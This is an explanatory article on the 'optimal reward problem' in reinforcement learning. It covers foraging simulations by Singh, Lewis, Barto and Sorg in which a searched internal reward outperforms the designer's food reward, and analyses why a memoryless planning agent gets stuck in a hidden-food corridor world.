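# Foraging experiments in which an internal reward outperforms the designer's reward for agents without memory

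## Background: agents, rewards and the search for a better reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical signal called the reward. The agent's designer usually chooses a reward that measures what the designer wants done, such as a point for each game won or each piece of food eaten. In 2009 Satinder Singh and Richard Lewis of the University of Michigan and Andrew Barto of the University of Massachusetts began a series of small simulations in which a computer search chose the reward instead. Jonathan Sorg joined them in 2010. Their agents live on grids of nine or thirty-six squares, and the researchers want them to eat as much as possible. The search tries many rewards and keeps the one under which the agent eats most. In the experiment where this made the largest difference,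 the agent cannot see food from a distance or remember where it has already looked. The reward the search found is given for eating and also for actions the agent has not taken recently. With this reward, the agent ate several hundred times as much as the same agent rewarded only for eating.

### How a foraging agent learns

In a simple foraging task, the agent is a bird looking for a worm on a grid of three rows and three columns. At each time step, it receives an observation, here its row and column, whether it is hungry, and whether there is a worm on its square. It then chooses an action, either moving in one of four directions or trying to eat, and receives a reward, for instance 1 if it has just eaten and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and the agent's task is to find a policy that brings in a lot of reward over time.

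Most such agents value a late reward less than an early one. They multiply it by a discount factor, written γ, for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, the value in these experiments, a worm ten steps away counts for about 0.90 of its full value and a worm a hundred steps away for about 0.37. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), stress that the discount is part of the agent's calculations. The researchers score an agent's lifetime by the number of meals, whatever γ the agent uses.

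The agent stores its estimates as Q-values. Q(s, a) is the discounted sum of future reward that the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can from then on. An agent with correct Q-values only needs to take the action with the highest value in its current state.

Q-learning adjusts these estimates directly from experience, one at a time. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and finds itself in state s′. It then makes the update

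Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, b) ]

where the maximum runs over the actions b open to it in s′, and the learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. Take α = 0.1 and let all estimates start at zero. The first worm lifts the value of eating on that square to 0.1. The value of the step that leads onto the square is still zero. It rises only when the agent next makes that step, and then to 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.01. The effect of a meal spreads backwards one square at a time, over many visits. So that it keeps coming across new things, the agent also takes a random action with some small probability ε.

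Other agents plan with a learned model instead. Such an agent counts what follows what: if it has taken action a in state s twenty times and landed in s′ on fifteen of them, its model gives that transition a probability of 15/20. After every step it recomputes all its Q-values from the model by repeating

Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, b)

until the values settle. Here T stands for the model's transition probabilities and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. A single meal can now change the estimates for the whole grid at once. The price is more computation and a heavy dependence on the model, because flawless planning with a wrong model still produces bad behaviour.

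### Hidden food and agents without memory

Both methods rely on the Markov assumption that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. If the worm always appeared in the same corner, the bird's observation would satisfy this assumption and could serve as the state.

Singh and colleagues built a world with partial observability, meaning that the bird's current observation leaves out something that matters for its next decision. Walls turn each of the grid's three rows into a dead-end corridor. A worm lies at the right-hand end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only from the same square. After the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at random at the end of one of the other two corridors. If the bird has just eaten in the top corridor, the new worm is equally likely to be in the middle or the bottom one. Suppose the bird tries the middle corridor, finds nothing and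 walks back to the entrance. The worm must be in the bottom corridor, but the bird's observation (this square, hungry, no worm here) is the same as it was on the way in.

A belief-state agent tracks the probability that a worm is in each of the three corridors. These probabilities are (0, ½, ½) after the meal and (0, 0, 1) after the failed trip, and the agent plans with them as part of its state. A memoryless agent treats the current observation as the full state. It still accumulates counts, a model and Q-values over a life of 10,000 steps, but it has no record of the recent past to use in its decisions. Its model cannot distinguish the way into the corridor from the way out, and its counts of worms found at the corridor's end combine visits when a worm might have been there with visits when none could have been.

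*The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) explains that the reward may depend on the agent's entire history, even when the agent plans as if its current observation were the complete state. For example, rewarding actions not taken recently requires a record of how long ago the agent took each action in each state. "Memoryless" therefore describes the state the agent uses to make decisions and does not limit the records used to compute its reward.

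### Designer reward and internal reward

The usual diagram of reinforcement learning shows the reward coming from the environment along with the observation. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, consider this seriously misleading for comparing such agents with animals. When an animal eats a worm, its own brain, not the worm, produces the reward signal, for example through its dopamine system. The paper therefore divides the environment into external and internal parts and puts the source of reward in the internal part. Sorg applies the point to engineering. Machines rarely have an outside critic to score each step, so the designer has to build one in and choose what it rewards.

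When the designer can choose which reward the agent learns from, there are two functions to distinguish. The designer reward scores what the designer wants, which here is food eaten. The papers also call it the objective reward or the fitness-based reward. The internal reward is the one the agent learns or plans from. Conventional practice uses a single function for both, which Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, call "confounded" reward. In the foraging worlds, a food-reward agent is one whose internal reward is the designer reward alone.

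Reinforcement learning algorithms make it fairly easy to give an agent a reward that differs from the designer's goal. Barto, Singh and Lewis observe in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that most of these algorithms assume nothing about the reward except perhaps that it is bounded, so a designer can compute it from anything, including the agent's own past. Sorg gives the example of a chess program. A reward for winning comes only at the end of a long game, so the designer might do better by also rewarding the capture of the enemy queen, even though capturing queens is not the designer's goal.

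Rewards of this sort have a bad reputation, with some justification. The field's standard textbook advises designers to use the reward to specify what they want achieved, never how to achieve it. Sorg recalls a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist received a small bonus for riding towards its goal and rode in circles when there was no penalty for riding away. Singh and colleagues accept the textbook's advice as a caution against guessing at helpful rewards by hand. They propose searching for the reward instead, and judging every candidate solely by the designer's score.

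### The optimal reward problem

Singh and colleagues state the search as an optimisation problem. In slightly simplified notation it reads

r∗ = arg max over r in R of 𝔼[ F(h) ], with w ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), w⟩.

A is the agent, including its learning method, parameters and limits. R is the set of internal rewards available to the designer, and A(r) is the agent using reward r from R. P is a probability distribution over worlds, and w is a world drawn from it. The history h is the full sequence of observations and actions over the agent's lifetime in w. It varies between runs because both the world and the agent involve chance. F gives the designer's score for a history, here the number of meals. 𝔼 is the average of this score over worlds and lifetimes, and "arg max" selects the reward with the highest average. The solution r∗ is therefore the best reward in R for this agent in these worlds,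 and it may differ for another agent.

If R contains the designer reward, the agent with r∗ by definition scores on average at least as well as the same agent with the designer reward, because the maximum over a set is at least as large as the value of any member. Sorg notes that this holds even if the agent adds up its rewards differently from the designer, for instance with a discount. The guarantee covers only the average, so the agent with r∗ may still score worse in a particular world. It also applies to the true maximum, which a search over a finite number of simulated lives only approximates. Singh and colleagues do not claim to have found the best possible rewards and are content with rewards that confer an advantage.

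This guarantee is weak, since it also holds for a set in which no reward beats the designer's. Experiments are needed to find out whether another reward does strictly better, by how much and why. The one exception is an agent that already earns the highest expected designer score any agent could earn, which theory shows cannot gain from a different reward. Sorg and colleagues therefore look for the source of the gain in the limits of bounded agents, which are restricted in what they can observe, remember, model or plan, or in how much time they have to learn.

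Sorg's Fish-or-Bait experiment shows that the best internal reward can differ greatly from the designer reward. The agent can observe everything in its world, but its time is limited. One corner of a grid holds an endless supply of worms and another an endless supply of fish. The designer reward is 0.04 for eating a worm and 1.0 for eating a fish, but to get a fish the agent has to pick up a worm and carry it across the grid uneaten. A Q-learning agent needs roughly 12,000 steps to learn this. Sorg ran a separate reward search for each length of life from 1,000 to 50,000 steps, at intervals of 1,000. For lives between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, which are long enough to learn fishing but too short to benefit from it, the best internal reward strongly favoured eating worms and punished eating fish. From 26,000 steps on, it did the opposite. Agents with the designer reward took up fishing only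 in lives of about 40,000 steps, even though Sorg had added to that reward the constant that helped them most.

The same example shows why an older, safer technique would not work. In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues worked out which additions to a reward leave the best policy unchanged. Designers can use these "shaping" rewards to speed up learning without the risk of teaching an agent to cycle in circles. Eric Wiewiora later showed that adding them is equivalent to starting with nonzero Q-values, which experience gradually overwrites. Singh and colleagues object that preserving the best policy is of little use to an agent that will never reach it. The memoryless bird in the corridors needs a reward that keeps influencing its behaviour throughout its life.

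### Two nested loops and the evolutionary reading

The reward search uses two nested loops. The outer loop goes through the candidate rewards and keeps the one with the highest average score. To score a candidate, the inner loop draws a world from P, resets the agent's Q-values, lets the agent learn with that reward for thousands of steps, and counts the meals. It repeats this for many worlds and returns the average. In the first experiments, which used Q-learning, Singh and colleagues also tested each candidate with a range of values for α and ε and used its best result, so that no reward scored poorly merely because the learning rate did not suit it. The search takes a lot of computation because evaluating each reward requires simulating many full lifetimes.

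The reward function carries over from one life to the next, but what the agent learns does not. This determines what each loop can learn. The outer loop can build into the reward whatever holds across all the worlds, such as the fact that eating raises the score, and the agent's peculiarities, which are the same in every world. The agent has to find out for itself where the food is in its particular world.

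Singh, Lewis and Barto interpret the outer loop as evolution and the inner loop as an animal's life. In this interpretation, F is fitness and meals stand in for offspring; the 2010 paper notes that procreation could just as well replace eating. The internal reward corresponds to what psychologists call primary reward, the things an animal finds rewarding from birth. The Q-values correspond to secondary reward, the learned signs that primary reward is coming.

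Harry Harlow reported in 1950 that rhesus monkeys would work for hours at mechanical puzzles without any external reward, and other experimenters found that hungry rats would sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating. Psychologists call this intrinsic motivation and contrast it with extrinsic motivation, such as working for food. Singh and colleagues treat the difference as one of degree. In their view, eating and exploring are both rewarding because both raised fitness in the past, though eating did so more directly.

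The early experiments solve an optimisation problem that can be interpreted as evolution, but they contain no population, inheritance or mutation. An earlier simulation by Ackley and Littman (1991) had all three. Its creatures inherited two neural networks, one for choosing actions and one for evaluating situations, so evolution shaped their goals as well as their behaviour. According to Singh, Lewis and Barto, that work differs from theirs in that it evolved secondary reward directly and had no general theory of what makes a reward good.

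Sorg's thesis replaces the natural selection of the earlier papers with a human designer, but it keeps one biological example, from the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels. Many people fear a snake even after hearing that it is harmless. People are poor at telling one kind of snake from another, and testing their own judgement could be fatal. A fear of all snakes would be excessive for an animal with perfect knowledge, but it makes up for that weakness in people.

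## Food in fixed places: the hungry-thirsty and boxes worlds

In the first two worlds in the series, the agent has little need for memory, because food stays in the same place for its whole life and the current observation contains nearly everything relevant to its next decision. But it has only a fixed number of steps in which to learn, and it explores crudely, by taking an occasional random action.

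Both worlds are six-by-six grids. Walls with gaps divide each grid into four rooms of nine squares. A move sometimes fails and leaves the agent where it was. The agent uses Q-learning with γ = 0.99, and its Q-values start as random numbers between −0.001 and 0.001, which affects the results. It lives one continuous life, with no resets to a starting square.

### The hungry-thirsty world

Food lies in one corner of the grid and water in another. The corners differ from life to life but stay fixed within each one. The agent can move, eat and drink, but eating works only at the food and drinking only at the water. Eating ends its hunger for one time step. After the agent drinks, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each later step, or after ten steps on average. The designer reward is one point for every step on which the agent is not hungry. Drinking earns no points, but eating fails while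 the agent is thirsty, so an agent that stays at the food soon cannot eat.

The difficulty depends on which corners hold the food and water. Booth, Knox and colleagues retested a modified version of this world in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). They count twelve placements, with food and water between 5 and 16 steps apart. If no move fails, an agent that has just drunk reaches food 5 steps away before thirst returns on about 59 per cent of its trips (0.9⁵), and food 16 steps away on about 19 per cent.

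The agent's state consists of its row, its column, whether it is hungry and whether it is thirsty. That makes 144 states and, with six actions, 864 Q-values to learn in a life of 75,000 steps. The rewards are much simpler. Each candidate depends only on hunger and thirst, never on location, so four numbers define it. In the 2009 paper Singh and colleagues let these numbers range from −1 to 1 and tried 3,240 combinations. The best was:

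| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Agents with this reward learn to go back and forth between food and water. They have to learn the route, since the reward contains no locations. The paper prints one learned policy, in which the agent moves up and down the corridor connecting the two corners. Off this corridor, its choices in the two rooms with the food and water are correct on all but three squares. Its choices in the other two rooms are mostly random because it rarely goes there.

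### Optimistic initial values

Singh and colleagues compare the best unrestricted reward with the best reward from each of two narrower classes. A simple food-based reward is positive when the agent has just eaten and zero otherwise. A two-valued food-based reward also depends only on whether the agent has just eaten, but either value can be any number, so hungry steps can have a small negative reward. Unrestricted rewards can also depend on thirst.

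The best unrestricted reward did better than the best two-valued reward, and the best simple reward did very poorly. The paper plots these results as curves over the agent's life and gives no table of totals, so the order is clearer than the size of the gaps. The best unrestricted reward is unlikely to have won merely by luck in a search over thousands of candidates, because many rewards beat the best two-valued one, and Singh and colleagues report differences significant at the 10⁻⁵ level.

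The simple rewards fail even though a two-valued reward is a simple reward plus a constant. In an endless task, adding a constant c to every reward raises every discounted sum by c/(1 − γ), or 100c, whatever the agent does, so the best policy stays the same. The constant does change how the agent's first estimates compare with the rewards it then receives.

Suppose a hungry agent stands next to a wall. By chance, its highest initial Q-value on this square, 0.001, is for walking into the wall, and the next highest is 0.0005. The learning rate α is 0.1. With a simple reward, walking into the wall brings a reward of zero and leaves the agent in the same state, so each update multiplies the Q-value by 0.999. Apart from its occasional random actions, the agent would walk into the wall about 700 times before the value fell below 0.0005. If each hungry step has a reward of −0.01, the first attempt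 subtracts a further 0.001 and brings the value down to about zero, so the agent immediately tries something else.

An agent that stayed hungry forever would collect a discounted total of −0.01/(1 − 0.99) = −1, so initial values near zero are far too high for an agent that has not yet found food. Researchers call such starting estimates optimistic initial values. Everywhere on the grid, each attempt lowers the estimate for the action just taken, which makes untried actions look better by comparison. The agent therefore explores systematically, without any explicit reward for exploring, until experience lowers the estimates to realistic levels. A reward that is never negative cannot make initial values near zero optimistic, and Singh and colleagues presume that this is why the simple rewards do so badly.

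A designer could produce the same effect without changing the hunger reward. Given the same random numbers, an agent with −0.01 for hunger, 0.50 for eating and initial values around 0 makes exactly the same choices as an agent with 0 for hunger, 0.51 for eating and initial values around 1, because the differences in reward and initial value cancel out in every update.

Singh and colleagues made the comparison fairer by tuning the learning rate and the exploration rate for every reward, but they did not tune the initial Q-values. Values near zero put the simple rewards at a disadvantage that has little to do with what they reward, so the two-valued rewards are the better standard for judging whether rewarding something other than food helps.

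### The thirst penalty

The thirst penalty is the reward for being hungry but not thirsty minus the reward for being hungry and thirsty. For the best reward, it is −0.01 − (−0.05) = 0.04. Singh and colleagues leave the two not-hungry states out of this measure because they rarely occur.

For each size of penalty, they plotted the highest score of any reward with that penalty. A food-based reward has a penalty of zero by definition. Every reward that beat the best food-based one had a positive penalty, but most positive penalties did not help. The scores peak sharply at a penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow range around this value does better than ignoring thirst.

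A small penalty probably helps because the benefit of drinking then shows up immediately in the reward. With a food-based reward, water is valuable only because it leads to later meals, and the effect of a meal has to spread back square by square from the food to the water. With the penalty, a drink raises the reward from −0.05 to −0.01 on the next step and keeps it there for ten steps on average.

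A rough calculation for the hardest placement, ignoring the discount and failed moves, suggests why a large penalty does harm. Suppose the agent sets out from the water towards food 16 steps away and turns back as soon as it becomes thirsty. It arrives in time on about 19 per cent of its trips and then eats about ten times, at 0.5 a meal, which averages about 0.9 per trip. It also walks an average of about eight steps back to the water while thirsty. At a penalty of 0.04 per step, this subtracts about 0.3, so the trip still yields a net gain. At 0.4 per step, it subtracts more than 3, and the agent collects more reward by staying at the water and drinking.

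In the experiment, some rewards kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time than the best reward did, but agents with those rewards ate too rarely to score well. The best reward ranked somewhere in the middle of the candidates for time spent not thirsty.

Booth and colleagues asked 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning to design a reward for this world by hand, and 53 per cent produced one whose best policy was wrong for at least some placements of food and water. One participant chose −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, 0.5 for having eaten while thirsty and 1.0 for having eaten while not thirsty. This reward works when food and water are in adjacent corners. When they are in opposite corners, its best policy is to remain hungry but not thirsty, collecting 0.5 at every step. In the reward that Singh and colleagues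 found, being hungry but not thirsty has a slightly negative value, so an agent never receives a positive reward for waiting at the water.

Most participants had set each state's reward by how good they thought the state was, without considering how rewards add up over time. Choosing between finished rewards is also hard. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, showed 11 practitioners pairs of rewards for a four-by-four grid. The practitioners picked the reward that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93 per cent of the time when they also saw a score for how well each reward's ranking of sample behaviours agreed with an expert's.

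### Does the penalty survive a retest?

Other researchers have long used the hungry-thirsty world as a test case. Some have evolved rewards for it by genetic programming, and *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022) uses it to compare methods that learn an internal reward. Booth and colleagues checked the thirst penalty most directly, with their own search over 5,196 rewards. They divided the agent's life into episodes of 200 steps and trained each Q-learning agent for 2,000 episodes, or 400,000 steps total.

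With γ = 0.99, as in the original experiment, the best reward Booth and colleagues found was −0.05 for both hungry states and 0.5 for both not-hungry states. This reward keeps the small negative value for hunger but drops the thirst penalty. They also tested 107 rewards with newer algorithms that use neural networks. For two of these algorithms, PPO and A2C, the best reward was the designer's, which is 1 for having eaten and 0 otherwise.

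They then asked whether rewards that do well for one agent also do well for another. Kendall's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and close to 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.07 between Q-learning agents with γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8, and 0.11 between learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05. Each score was an average over only ten agents, so chance explains some of the disagreement between rankings, but not the extreme cases, which Booth and colleagues repeated 1,000 times. One reward gave −1 in every state except 0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty. Agents with γ = 0.8 and this reward spent at least 86,000 of their 400,000 steps not hungry, while those with γ = 0.99 spent at most about 20,000.

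Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, because a reward tuned to one algorithm can spoil a comparison with another. In the optimal reward problem, the result is expected, because the best reward is defined for a particular agent. The 0.04 penalty was found for one kind of Q-learning agent with a lifetime of 75,000 steps, and a designer would have to search again for a different agent. The retest does not show why the penalty disappeared. Its agents had more than five times as many steps to learn the value of water from food alone, which would make a penalty less useful, but the division into episodes and the fixed learning and exploration rates may also have contributed.

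### The boxes world

In the boxes world, two boxes stand in two of the grid's four corners, which gives six possible arrangements. The agent can open a closed box when it is on the same square. The box is then half-open for one time step and fully open after that. A closed box contains prey that escapes once the box is fully open, so the agent has to eat it on the step after opening the box. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 at each step, with new prey inside. Each meal is worth one point to the designer.

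A candidate reward can depend on whether the agent has just eaten and on the state of the two boxes, but not on where the agent is. Seven combinations of these conditions can occur, and a reward assigns a number to each. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 rewards. They used earlier trials in this world to choose which values to include, so the search was exhaustive only within a set they had already narrowed.

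Singh and colleagues ran the experiment under two conditions. In the constant condition, the agent lives for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always contain food. In the step condition, it lives for 20,000 steps and the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000, so no agent can score in that half of its life, whatever its reward. The researchers compare this first half to a period of play before an animal has to feed itself.

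The search found these rewards:

| Situation | Constant: best | Constant: best two-valued | Step: best | Step: best two-valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
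| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Both two-valued rewards again give a small negative value for hunger, and both again did far better than the best simple reward. The best unrestricted rewards also add a bonus for opening a box. In the constant condition, a hungry agent receives 0.1 or 0.2 when a box is half-open, before it has eaten anything. In the step condition, it receives −0.01, which is still negative but higher than the −0.05 it receives on every other hungry step, and an agent that maximises reward responds only to the difference.

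That difference matters most in the first half of the step condition. Under the two-valued reward, every step without food brings the same −0.01, so the agent has no lasting reason to prefer any action, including opening boxes. Under the best reward, opening a box is the only way to do better than −0.05, so the agent learns to reach and open the boxes. When food appears at step 10,000, this agent starts eating at a nearly constant rate. The agent with the two-valued reward starts slowly and speeds up as it discovers that boxes now contain food.

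The best reward also changes what the agent does once it knows the world. With the two-valued reward, the agent mostly stays near one box, waits for it to close, opens it and eats, whereas with the best reward it runs back and forth and eats from both boxes. The reward values in the table favour this behaviour, since a meal brings 0.7 or 0.5 if the other box is still open and only 0.3 if it has closed.

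Running brings in more food in most arrangements because an open box takes ten steps on average to close, while the walk between the boxes averages fewer than ten across the six arrangements. Singh and colleagues chose the closing probability by experiment so that running would be the better strategy. The result therefore shows that a reward search can find such a strategy where one exists, but it is weak evidence of how common such worlds are.

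As with thirst, the extra reward can be too strong. Under some candidate rewards, agents kept both boxes open even more often than under the best reward, but they moved on to the next box without stopping to eat.

### A short life as the limit

In most of these experiments, a reward for food alone would have been enough if the agents had lived long enough. Q-learning approaches the best policy if the world does not change, the observation serves as a full state and the agent keeps trying everything. Singh and colleagues say that an agent with a long enough life could then learn to eat as much as possible from this reward. Their agents generally die before then. The designer also counts every meal from the first step, so an agent that learns a good policy early beats one that learns a slightly better policy late. Unlike Sorg's Fish-or-Bait experiment, these two experiments do not measure how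 the internal reward's advantage changes with the length of life.

The step condition poses a problem beyond slow learning, because the world changes halfway through the agent's life. Singh and colleagues use this to argue against relying on shaping rewards, whose influence fades as the agent learns. A shaping reward for opening boxes would help only if the habit survived 10,000 steps without food. The reward that the search found favours opening boxes throughout the agent's life. The search could find such a reward because it scored whole lives, including the half with food, whereas nothing in an agent's first 10,000 steps indicates that food is coming.

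For the same reason, a better memory would not have helped these agents. In the step condition, a complete record of the first half would contain only empty boxes. In the other experiments, the agent's current observation contains all the information its past could give it about the present. The agent can sense the state of both boxes from any square. Boxes close, and thirst returns, with the same probability at every step, however long the agent has waited. Singh and colleagues chose this rule for the boxes because otherwise an agent that remembered when it had opened a box could have predicted when it would close.

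In both searches, the rewards can depend on the agent's past only through its current hunger, its thirst and the state of the boxes. The gains come from faster learning and better exploration, and they cannot show whether a reward can make up for missing memory. Testing that requires a partially observable world, like the one with the hidden worm.

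## Hidden food in three corridors: why an agent rewarded only for eating gets stuck

In the worlds with fixed food, an agent can return to where it last ate for its next meal. In the second experiment of their 2010 paper, Singh and colleagues move the food after every meal, and the agent cannot see the new location.

### The world and the agent

The world is the three-by-three grid described above, whose left-hand column connects three dead-end corridors. A move always succeeds unless a wall or the edge of the grid blocks it, in which case the bird stays where it is. Eating works only on the worm's square.

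After each meal the bird is satiated for one step, and the next worm appears in one of the other two corridors. The bird needs five moves to get from the end of one corridor to the end of a neighbouring one (two out, one along the left-hand column and two in), and six to get from the end of the top corridor to the end of the bottom one.

The bird has only 15 possible observations: hungry on any of the nine squares with no worm there, hungry at any of the three ends with a worm there, and satiated at any of the three ends. None of them records where the bird has already looked.

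The agent is the kind of planner described above, which learns its model by counting and replans after every step. Until the agent has tried an action in a given situation, its model predicts that the action will change nothing. The agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, breaking ties at random. The Q-learning agents in the other worlds occasionally took a random action instead, but this one does not.

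The food-reward agent receives 1 when it is satiated and 0 otherwise. A small negative reward for hunger helped the Q-learning agents, but it would make no difference here because the planner recomputes its Q-values until they converge, so their starting values have no effect. Singh and colleagues therefore needed only one food-based reward for the comparison, and an unlucky choice of reward values cannot explain the agent's result.

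### How the bird gets stuck

With this reward, the bird ate an average of 1.086 worms in 10,000 steps. Singh and colleagues explain that its model "hallucinates" food where the bird has found it before. Sorg adds that the agent tends to try the same location repeatedly. Neither source gives a step-by-step trace, but we can reconstruct one from their description of the agent.

At the start of its life, the bird has never eaten, so its model contains no route to a reward. Every action has a value of zero, so the bird chooses at random on every step until, by chance, it steps onto a worm and eats it. On this grid, that takes a calculated average of at most 180 steps, wherever the bird starts.

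Suppose the bird finds its first worm the first time it enters the end square of the top corridor. Its model then has only one record of moving right from the corridor's halfway square, and that move led to a worm, so the model assigns a probability of 1 to finding a worm there next time. But the new worm is in one of the other two corridors, and none can appear in the top one until the bird has eaten elsewhere.

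Once the bird has stepped out to the halfway square, its best plan according to the model is to go straight back in. It keeps stepping out and back in, finding nothing each time, and the estimate drops to 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4. After n empty visits the estimate is 1/(n + 1), which never reaches zero.

In the bird's model, the only food is at the end of the top corridor. If the bird reached the ends of the other two corridors while wandering, it found no worm there, so the model's probability of finding one is zero. If it never reached them, the untried move into the end square has no effect in the model. Going anywhere but the top corridor therefore only delays the next attempt. Since each step of delay reduces the value by 1 per cent, the bird keeps taking the shortest way back.

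A short calculation shows why thousands of failures do not change this. Let p be the current estimate, W the value of standing on a worm and V the value of the halfway square. A failed attempt costs one step in and one step out, so

V = γ[ pW + (1 − p)γV ], which gives V = γpW / (1 − γ²(1 − p)).

A life of 10,000 steps has room for about 5,000 attempts. With p = 1/5,000, V is still about 1 per cent of W, roughly fifty times the value of a single attempt, because the plan includes many further attempts. In the model, each attempt is independent and has the same small chance of success, but in the actual world a corridor found empty stays empty until the bird has eaten again.

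In exact arithmetic, the bird would go in and out forever. But Sorg's program treats action values that differ by less than 0.0001 as equal, so the bird would start to wander again once its estimate had fallen far enough. This would take longer than any of the experiments lasted, because the rule about untried actions makes W large. When the bird has just eaten, each action it has not yet tried in that situation appears to leave it satiated forever. At one point per step, that is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, which makes W 99. After 200,000 steps, the value of going back in would still be about 0.0005 higher than that of the next-best action.

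The measured average of 1.086 meals fits a bird that eats once by luck and then gets stuck. Singh and colleagues report that this happened in most of the worlds they sampled. An average above one means some birds ate again. For example, a bird that starts on a worm can eat without having recorded any way into that square, so it goes back to wandering and finds a second worm. The paper gives ±0.037 as the standard deviation of the average, but this label must be wrong, because meals come in whole numbers, and whole numbers with an average of 1.086 have a standard deviation of at least 0.28.

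Running the agent longer hardly helps. Sorg and colleagues ran the same agent in the same world for 200,000 steps and measured 0.0000086 worms per step, or about 1.7 per run. With twenty times as many steps, the agent ate on average less than one additional worm. The trace does not fully explain even this small increase, but a few exceptional birds could. A bird that has found worms in all three corridors never gets stuck for good, because it switches to another corridor once its estimate for the current one falls far enough.

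Taking an occasional random action, as the Q-learning agents do, would not have freed the bird either. To get from the halfway square of the top corridor to the end of the middle one, it would have to make four moves in a row against its plan. If it knows the way back from each square, any planned step along the way would take it back towards the top corridor. With a random action on one step in ten and five actions to choose from, the chance of making all four moves in a row is (0.1/5)⁴, or about one in six million.

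### Why random movement works better

For comparison, Singh and colleagues tested an agent that chooses among its five actions at random. It ate 60.51 worms per life, more than fifty times as many as the food-reward agent. It still foraged poorly, because three of its five actions have no effect in the halfway square of a corridor, and when it stands on a worm, it is as likely to walk away as to eat. Solving this random walk gives an average of 165 steps between worms, or 60.6 worms in 10,000 steps, close to the experimental result.

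Sixteen years earlier, Satinder Singh had helped to explain why randomness can be useful to an agent without memory. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) describes a world with two states that look identical to the agent. In the first state, action B takes the agent to the other state and gives a reward of R, while action A leaves it where it is and gives a reward of −R. In the second state, the two actions swap roles.

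An agent that could tell the states apart would earn R on every step. A memoryless agent with a fixed rule must choose A every time or B every time. At best it earns R once, by starting in the state where its action is the right one. That action takes it to the other state, where it loses R on every later step by repeating the action. If it tosses a coin instead, it is right half the time and averages zero. If the discount factor is above ½, the coin's advantage over any fixed rule grows without limit as R increases. The loss from tossing a coin instead of seeing the state also grows without limit.

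The corridors create a similar trap. A fixed memoryless rule must prescribe one action for the halfway square of each corridor when the bird is hungry. If the action is to move right, a bird coming out of an empty end turns round and goes back in. If it is to move left, a bird coming from the entrance never reaches the end. Any fixed rule therefore allows at most two meals in a lifetime: one if the bird starts on a worm in a corridor it can leave, and one in the corridor where it then gets trapped. The food-reward agent can change its rule as its counts change, but after the first meal it usually settles on moving right in one halfway square, which traps it in that corridor.

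A bird that chooses at random in the halfway square will eventually leave, and it can do so without wasting as many steps as the agent in the experiment. Suppose it always eats a worm on its square and otherwise chooses with equal probability among the moves that take it to another square. This bird needs no memory, and it eats about once every 44 steps on average, or 229 worms in 10,000 steps. That is nearly four times the published baseline of 60 worms for completely random actions, so beating 60 worms is not enough to show that a reward produces an efficient search.

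The 1994 paper also analyses what Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, learns when it treats observations as states. Under a fixed exploration policy that keeps trying every action, its values converge to averages over the hidden states behind each observation. The weights depend on how often the agent visits each hidden state, so the learned values depend partly on the agent's behaviour.

The bird's counts have the same weakness. A bird that searched the two possible corridors in turn would find the worm in the first corridor half the time and in the second otherwise. It would average 1.5 visits to corridor ends per meal, so two-thirds of those visits would succeed. In the same world, the trapped bird's success rate falls towards one in several thousand. Both rates depend on how the bird searches, but the planner treats its estimate as a fixed property of the corridor.

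Williams and Singh (1998), in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, tested an algorithm that learns how often to choose each action in each situation. In one test, the agent moves around a grid of eleven squares and receives 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for reaching the trap and −0.04 for every other move. It senses only walls immediately to its east or west and whether it has reached the goal or the trap. The best fixed memoryless rule earns 0.024 per step. The random policy the algorithm learned earned 0.047, and an earlier method with memory had reached 0.12. In a second test, the agent assigned incoming jobs to three servers without seeing how busy they were. It placed 95 per cent of the jobs, compared with 87 per cent for the best fixed rule. Williams and Singh present single runs, which they describe as representative.

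*Learning Policies with External Memory* cites a proof by Littman that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. It also notes that some learning algorithms do much better than Q-learning when they treat observations as states. The bird's near-total failure thus results from the combination of missing memory and a planner that treats its model as correct and almost never acts at random. A different memoryless agent with the same food reward might have done considerably better.

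### What a perfect memory can earn

Sorg and colleagues built a belief-state agent for the same world to find out how much the lack of memory hurts performance. This agent also has to learn its model from experience.

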